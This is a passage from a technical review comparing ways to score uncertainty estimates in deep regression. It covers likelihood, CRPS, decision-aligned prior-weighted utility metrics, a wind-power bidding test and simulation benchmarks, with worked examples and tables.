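Tuning can also favour a method without any change to its training. Mi and colleagues tried six noise strengths at several places in a network, did the same with dropout rates, and reported the scores for the best settings. The only comparable setting for an ensemble was the number of networks. If evaluators choose the best of two dozen variants by their AUSE on the test set, some of the winner's lead will be luck. They can avoid this by choosing the settings on validation data, using the test set only once, and reporting the prediction error next to every ranking score.

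## Likelihood and decision-based scores

A model can improve a ranking score by making its predictions worse, as happened with the shifted predictions in the five-point example. A proper scoring rule, by contrast, has its best expected value when the forecaster reports the true distribution of the outcome, so on average neither a shifted prediction nor a σ of the wrong size can improve it. Two such rules for regression are the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

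### NLL and CRPS

The NLL is the average of minus the log of the density that the model gave to each observed value. For normal distributions and N test points,

NLL = ½ log 2π + (1/N) Σ [ log σᵢ + (yᵢ − F(xᵢ))² / (2σᵢ²) ]

Apart from the constant, this is the loss that trains a network to predict its own variance.

Without the constant, method A scores 11.15 and method B scores 3.23, where lower is better. The fifth point, where A has an error of 10 and a σ of 1, contributes 10 of A's 11.15. On the other four points alone, A would score 1.43 and B 3.14.

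The CRPS looks at every possible threshold t. The forecast implies a probability P(t) that the outcome will be at most t, and the outcome then turns out to be below the threshold or above it. The score adds up the squared differences:

CRPS = ∫ (P(t) − 1[y ≤ t])² dt

Here 1[y ≤ t] is 1 if y is at most t and 0 otherwise. An equivalent form is E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. Schneider and colleagues use the version of this formula for several outputs, called the energy score. For a normal forecast with z = (y − F(x))/σ, the CRPS is

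σ · [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The result has the units of y, and for a forecast with σ = 0 it equals the absolute error.

The average CRPS is 3.10 for method A and 2.99 for method B. Both are lower than the MAE of 4, which is the score the predictions would get without uncertainties. The gap between the methods is small because the CRPS grows linearly with a large error, while the NLL grows with the square of the ratio of the error to σ. If the fifth error were 100, the NLL would be about 1,001 for A and 43 for B, while the CRPS would be 21.1 and 21.0. The CRPS is therefore less sensitive to a faulty label, but it also barely penalizes A for assigning a small σ to its worst prediction.

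### Objections to the likelihood

Sluijterman and colleagues object that the likelihood measures accuracy as well as uncertainty, so a method with worse uncertainties can still score better if its predictions are more accurate. Their example is the paper that introduced dropout as an uncertainty method. Dropout matched or beat two older methods in likelihood on all ten benchmark data sets, but it also had a lower RMSE on nine of them, so the likelihoods alone do not show whether its uncertainties were better.

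This mixing suits someone choosing a complete system. To compare uncertainties alone, one can again hold the predictions fixed. A constant σ equal to the RMSE is a useful baseline. In the example it scores 2.13, so both methods do worse than a model that assigns the same uncertainty to all five points.

A further calculation separates errors of scale from errors of pattern. Multiplying every σ by the factor that minimizes the NLL lowers A's score from 11.15 to 2.96 and B's from 3.23 to 2.22. Most of A's penalty thus came from uncertainties that were too small overall, but even after the correction neither method beats the constant. (In real use, the factor should come from validation data.)

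The NLL is defined for a full distribution, which most deep regression methods do not supply, but its Gaussian formula can score a prediction and its σ alone. The formula's expected value depends on the errors only through their mean square, so for unbiased predictions the true standard deviation minimizes it whatever the shape of the error distribution. It does not measure whether a model gets that shape right. With the CRPS, if an evaluator assumes a normal distribution and the errors follow a different one, the σ that gives the best score will generally differ from the standard deviation of the errors.

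The objection that the NLL is sensitive to single points is harder to answer. In the tests of Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues, the NLL needed more test points to stabilize than AUSE or the calibration error did. With correct uncertainties, normal errors and constant σ, chance moves the NLL by only about 0.02 on a test set of 1,000 points. A few values of σ that are far too small can move it much more. Whether this is a fault depends on how the uncertainties will be used. If another program will treat σ as a standard deviation, an error of ten standard deviations is a serious failure, and the score should penalize it heavily. An evaluator who suspects bad labels can check the points that contribute most to the NLL, which is safer than removing them unchecked.

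The NLL also has no natural zero. Its lowest attainable value is that of the true distribution, which is unknown for real data. Switching from metres to millimetres adds 6.9 to every model's score, so only differences between models on the same data are meaningful. This also undermines the test described earlier, in which Wibbeke and colleagues checked whether each measure got worse by at least 3%, because a percentage change in the NLL depends on the units.

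### Two proper rules can disagree

Every proper scoring rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, but real models never predict that distribution exactly. Schneider and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether a model has reached the minimum expected score, which limits the value of properness for benchmarks. Different proper rules can also rank the same two wrong forecasts in different orders. The table shows the expected penalty for reporting the wrong σ when the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1.

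| Reported σ | NLL above its minimum | CRPS above its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 1.81 |

Reporting twice the true σ gives a better expected NLL than reporting half of it, but a worse expected CRPS. Which ranking is right depends on how much overconfidence and excessive caution would each harm the user.

### What it means for a score to match a decision

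Schneider and colleagues start from those costs. They consider a family of decision problems that differ in one number, such as a price. In each problem, a model's predictions would earn some payoff. A score is decision-aligned with the family if some weighting of the problems makes the weighted total payoff rank any two sets of predictions exactly as the score does, including ties. The weighting must be the same for every data set. Schneider and colleagues call it a prior because it expresses a belief about which problems users will face.

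Their main example for regression is abstention. For each input, a user either acts on the prediction and incurs a loss equal to the squared error, or abstains, for instance by asking an expert, and incurs a fixed loss λ. A user who trusts σ expects a squared error of σ², so their best rule is to act on the prediction when σ² ≤ λ and abstain otherwise.

The table gives the average loss per point from applying the rule to the five test points, whose squared errors are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 100.

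| λ | Method A | Method B | Always abstain | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8 | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 24.6 | 9.4 | 9 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 26.8 | 10.0 | 20 | 10.0 |
| 30 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 30 | 12.0 |

Always predicting gives a loss of 26. At λ = 20, method B leads to the best decision on every point, while following method A is slightly worse than ignoring uncertainty. When the loss for abstaining is small, both methods do worse than always abstaining, because each assigns σ = 1 to a prediction whose error is much larger.

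The cost depends on the size of the σ values as well as their order. If B's uncertainties were ten times as large, the rule at λ = 20 would abstain on every point and the cost would double.

### Why scores of the whole test set cannot match

In the abstention problem, the total cost is a sum with one term per test point, so changing σ for one point changes the total by the same amount whatever the model predicted for the others. Schneider and colleagues prove that, for any score aligned with such a problem, whether a change to one prediction improves the score cannot depend on the other predictions either.

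The area under a retention curve, which averages the error of the remaining points as the most uncertain ones are removed, fails this condition. Their counterexample has two points, both with an observed value of 0. The first prediction is 1 and the second is 0, so only the first is wrong. If the second σ is 1, raising the first σ from 0.1 to 10 improves the area from 0.75 to 0.25, because the wrong prediction is now removed first. If the second σ is 0.01, the same change has no effect, because the wrong prediction was already removed first.

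Calibration error fails for a similar reason. Widening one interval until it contains its observation improves the score if too few observations fall inside their intervals, and worsens it if too many do.

The proof shows that these scores cannot agree with payoffs on every possible prediction. Experiments are needed to find out whether they disagree on the models people actually compare.

### The weighting hidden in the likelihood

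The NLL does match the abstention problem, provided that every σ² and every λ lies above some small positive number ε. The matching weight for a cost λ is ε/λ². To see why, take one test point and add up what users with different values of λ would pay. Those with λ below σ² abstain and pay λ. Those with λ above σ² predict and pay the squared error e². The weighted total is

∫ from ε to σ² of λ · (ε/λ²) dλ + e² · ∫ from σ² to ∞ of (ε/λ²) dλ = ε [ log(σ²/ε) + e²/σ² ]

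This is 2ε times the point's contribution to the NLL, plus a constant. The first integral would be infinite without the lower limit ε, so the score doesn't match the NLL if costs can be arbitrarily close to zero.

The weighting explains why the NLL penalizes method A so heavily. At the fifth point, σ² is 1, so every user whose cost of abstaining, λ, is above 1 incurs a loss of 100. Half of the penalty at that point comes from users with λ between 1 and 2, and only 5% from users with λ above 20. If an expert's opinion costs about 20, the NLL mostly measures losses that nobody will incur.

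Schneider and colleagues call this weighting pathological because using it amounts to expecting almost negligible costs of abstaining. That is a little harsh for a general-purpose score. Always abstaining adds the same amount to the score over costs from 1 to 10 as over costs from 10 to 100, so no scale of cost dominates the contribution from abstaining. The weighting makes some sense when the evaluator knows nothing about the scale of the costs, but evaluators usually have some idea of it.

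The mean squared error is the opposite extreme. It corresponds to an infinite λ, where users always predict and σ has no influence.

### Prior-weighted utility

As a remedy, Schneider and colleagues propose that evaluators state their weighting in advance. A prior-weighted utility metric uses those weights to average the loss over a family of decisions. For abstention, they express λ as a share of the variance of the target values and give it a distribution that peaks at 10%, with 90% of the weight between about 3% and 36%.

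A second metric covers selection problems, in which a user picks the top k cases from a large pool, ranked by predicted value minus γσ², where γ measures risk aversion. The score is the average observed value of the chosen cases, again minus γσ². Because the score includes the model's own σ², a model can raise it by understating its uncertainty. This conflicts with the general claim that these metrics are proper scoring rules. The abstention metric does not have this problem, because its score depends only on the decision and the outcome.

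To test the metrics, Schneider and colleagues trained ten regression models, from linear regression and random forests to transformers and a deep ensemble, on five small public data sets. They ranked the models by each score and by the payoff at five values of λ drawn from their chosen distribution, then measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's coefficient. The table gives the median coefficient over 100 repetitions for the abstention problem.

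| Data set | NLL | Mean squared error | Calibration error | Retention area | Prior-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Car fuel use | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Building energy | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Power plant | −0.27 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.33 |
| Wine quality | −0.48 | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0.66 |

The tailored metric, in the last column, is expected to do best because the payoffs came from the same decision problem and weighting. The failures of the other scores are more informative. On wine quality, choosing by NLL would have favoured the less useful model in about three out of four comparisons. On building energy, the retention area did nearly as well as the tailored metric, although it provably cannot match that metric in general.

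A fairer test gives the metric the wrong weighting. Moving the peak of the true costs from 10% of the variance to 20% did not change agreement, and moving it to 50% or 90% reduced agreement slightly. The metric stayed among the best throughout, so a rough idea of the cost may be enough.

The main comparison omits the CRPS, which would have been a natural score to include. The closest evidence comes from a smaller test with five models and several outputs per input. In that test, the energy score had a higher median agreement with the payoff than the prior-weighted metric, but its range extended below zero, while the prior-weighted metric's did not.

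### Selling wind power

The most realistic regression test used payoffs from an electricity market. By noon each day, a wind farm operator must offer power for every hour of the next day, and any shortfall or surplus is settled at a price unknown in advance. Schneider and colleagues used a bidding rule from Bruninx and colleagues, under which the operator may hold back when the forecast is too uncertain. They trained the ten models on data from a Belgian wind farm for June to November 2024 and calculated what each would have earned in December. They then resampled the days in December 100 times to estimate how much the earnings varied.

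| Score | Median agreement with earnings | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| Calibration error | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Retention area | −0.07 | −0.42 to 0.38 |
| Prior-weighted utility, abstention | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Prior-weighted utility, selection | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

The result from Schneider and colleagues is better evidence against relying on the usual scores than for their new metrics. They describe their metrics as the only ones with stable positive agreement, but that is too strong. All the ranges include zero, and a coefficient of 0.16 means that the metric ordered about 26 of the 45 pairs of models correctly, when guessing would get 22 or 23. The data also cover only one month at one wind farm.

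Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a metric with an adjustable weighting can be tuned to favour a particular model. They recommend stating the weighting, reporting metrics for at least two kinds of decision, and including the conventional scores. Plotting the cost against λ, as in the five-point table, avoids choosing weights and lets readers look up the result at the λ that applies to them.

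### A related family for classification and generation

Estienne and colleagues developed a similar idea for classifiers and text-generation systems, not for regression. In the basic version, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and rejecting an answer carries a penalty of γ. The user accepts an answer if the system's stated probability of being wrong is at most γ. Their ECUASₙ metrics average the resulting penalty over all relevant values of γ, with weights proportional to γⁿ⁻¹. At n = 0, the metric penalizes confident mistakes extremely heavily. Estienne and colleagues recommend this setting where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. As n grows, the metric approaches a plain count of errors.

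They criticize the area under the risk–coverage curve mainly because it ignores the size of the uncertainties. The integral behind their metrics has the same form as the one for abstention in regression. The NLL's weighting of 1/λ² would correspond to n = −1, which lies outside their family and puts even more emphasis on low costs. Extending the family to regression would also require an upper limit on uncertainty, which exists for the probability of a wrong answer but not for a variance.

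### When order is enough

Some decisions depend only on the order of the uncertainties. A laboratory that can recheck 10% of its predictions will choose those with the largest σ, whatever their scale. A ranking score suits this decision better than one that also penalizes miscalibration. The most relevant number is the error that remains after the rechecks, which is a single point on the sparsification or retention curve rather than the area under it.

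Ranking the uncertainties correctly can also be enough when abstention has a known cost. The rule σ² ≤ λ requires σ to have the right size, but a user with labelled validation data can instead choose the threshold on σ that gives the lowest cost on those data. If B's uncertainties were ten times as large, a threshold of 40 would restore the cost of 10 at λ = 20. The chosen threshold is reliable only while new data resemble the validation data.

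Choosing which inputs to label next also requires ranking them, but by the uncertainty that more data could reduce. A ranking that closely follows total error may select inputs where the observations are merely noisy and another label would improve the model little. An ordinary test set cannot reveal this problem because it does not separate noise from the model's mistakes.

### Simulations with a known truth

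With simulated data, an evaluator can check the estimates of noise and of ignorance separately. Sluijterman and colleagues distinguish prediction intervals, which should contain a new observation, from confidence intervals, which should contain the true function value.

Testing confidence intervals requires more than one simulated data set. Suppose the data follow y = ax plus noise, and a model gives a correct 95% interval for the slope a. If that interval contains the true slope, the resulting intervals for ax contain the true value at every x; otherwise they all miss it, except at x = 0. Coverage on a single data set is therefore 100% or practically 0%, even though the method is correct. Sluijterman and colleagues simulate the data 100 times, retrain the model each time, and compute the coverage separately for each input. Their score is the average squared difference between these coverages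 and the nominal level.

One of their simulations compared dropout with the bootstrap, which trains each network on a random resample of the data. Both methods assumed constant noise, but the noise varied with the input. For 90% prediction intervals, average coverage was 86% for the bootstrap and 83% for dropout, so a test of average coverage would favour the bootstrap. However, the bootstrap's intervals were far too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others, and it had the worse score, 0.011 against 0.005 for dropout (lower is better).

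Another simulation had few training points in the middle of the input range. For 80% prediction intervals, dropout's coverage of 83% was closer to the target than the bootstrap's 87%. But dropout's confidence intervals narrowed where data were scarce, when they should have widened, as the bootstrap's did.

*A framework for benchmarking uncertainty in deep regression* (Schmähling, Martin and Elster, 2021) adds a reference for how small the uncertainty could be. The true function is a weighted sum of known nonlinear functions, such as sine waves, and the noise level is known. A statistical model that is given these functions and only has to estimate the weights can calculate its uncertainty exactly, so its 95% intervals have 95% coverage at every input. No unbiased method can report a smaller uncertainty without understating its typical error. A network cannot be expected to match this reference,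 which is given much more information about the problem, but the comparison shows whether wide intervals are due to the data or to the method.

In one experiment, networks were trained on 50 points from a sum of four sine waves, and this was repeated 50 times with new noise. As the frequency of the waves increased, the networks' errors grew but dropout's uncertainties hardly did, so its coverage fell well below 95%. Ensembles trained on resampled data or with deliberately perturbed inputs stayed near 95% coverage, then approached 100% because their uncertainties had become too large. In a second experiment, with polynomials of several variables, every deep learning method had poor coverage at the input tested outside the training range. With 50 repetitions, a coverage of 95% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences in coverage may be due to chance.

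Simulation also removes the ceiling on rank correlation, because an evaluator can compare the predicted σ with the true σ instead of with a single random error. A perfect method then scores 1 if the true σ varies.

Simulations take a lot of computing time and are less realistic than real data. A bootstrap of 50 networks, retrained for 100 simulations, requires 5,000 networks for one data set. A method that does well on sine waves may do badly on molecules or street scenes. For more realism, Sluijterman and colleagues fitted one random forest to Boston house prices and another to its squared errors, then treated the two forests as the true function and the true noise variance. The inputs are real, but the simulated function and variance are as simple as the forests, whose trees had at most three levels of splits, and the noise is normal by construction. Simulations are most useful for learning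 why a method fails and for testing estimates of ignorance, which real data cannot test directly.

### Matching the score to the use

| Use of the uncertainty | Suitable score | Report alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a fixed share of predictions for review | Remaining error at that share | The same for a simple proxy, such as the predicted value |
| Choosing inputs to label | Accuracy after retraining with the new labels | The same for randomly chosen inputs |
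| Abstaining at a known cost | Average cost on test data | Cost of always predicting and of always abstaining |
| Abstaining at a cost known only roughly | Cost plotted against λ, or prior-weighted utility | The weighting, fixed in advance |
| Giving a range for a single prediction | Interval score at the required level | Coverage and mean width, also within relevant groups |
| Passing σ to a calculation that needs a standard deviation | Gaussian NLL with the predictions held fixed | Average squared z-score, overall and in groups |
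| Forecasting whether a value will pass various thresholds | CRPS | Calibration at the thresholds that matter most |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Share of pairs in which the unfamiliar input has the larger σ | How the unfamiliar inputs were chosen |
| Studying a method's estimate of its own ignorance | Coverage of the true function, input by input, in simulations | Interval width compared with a reference model |
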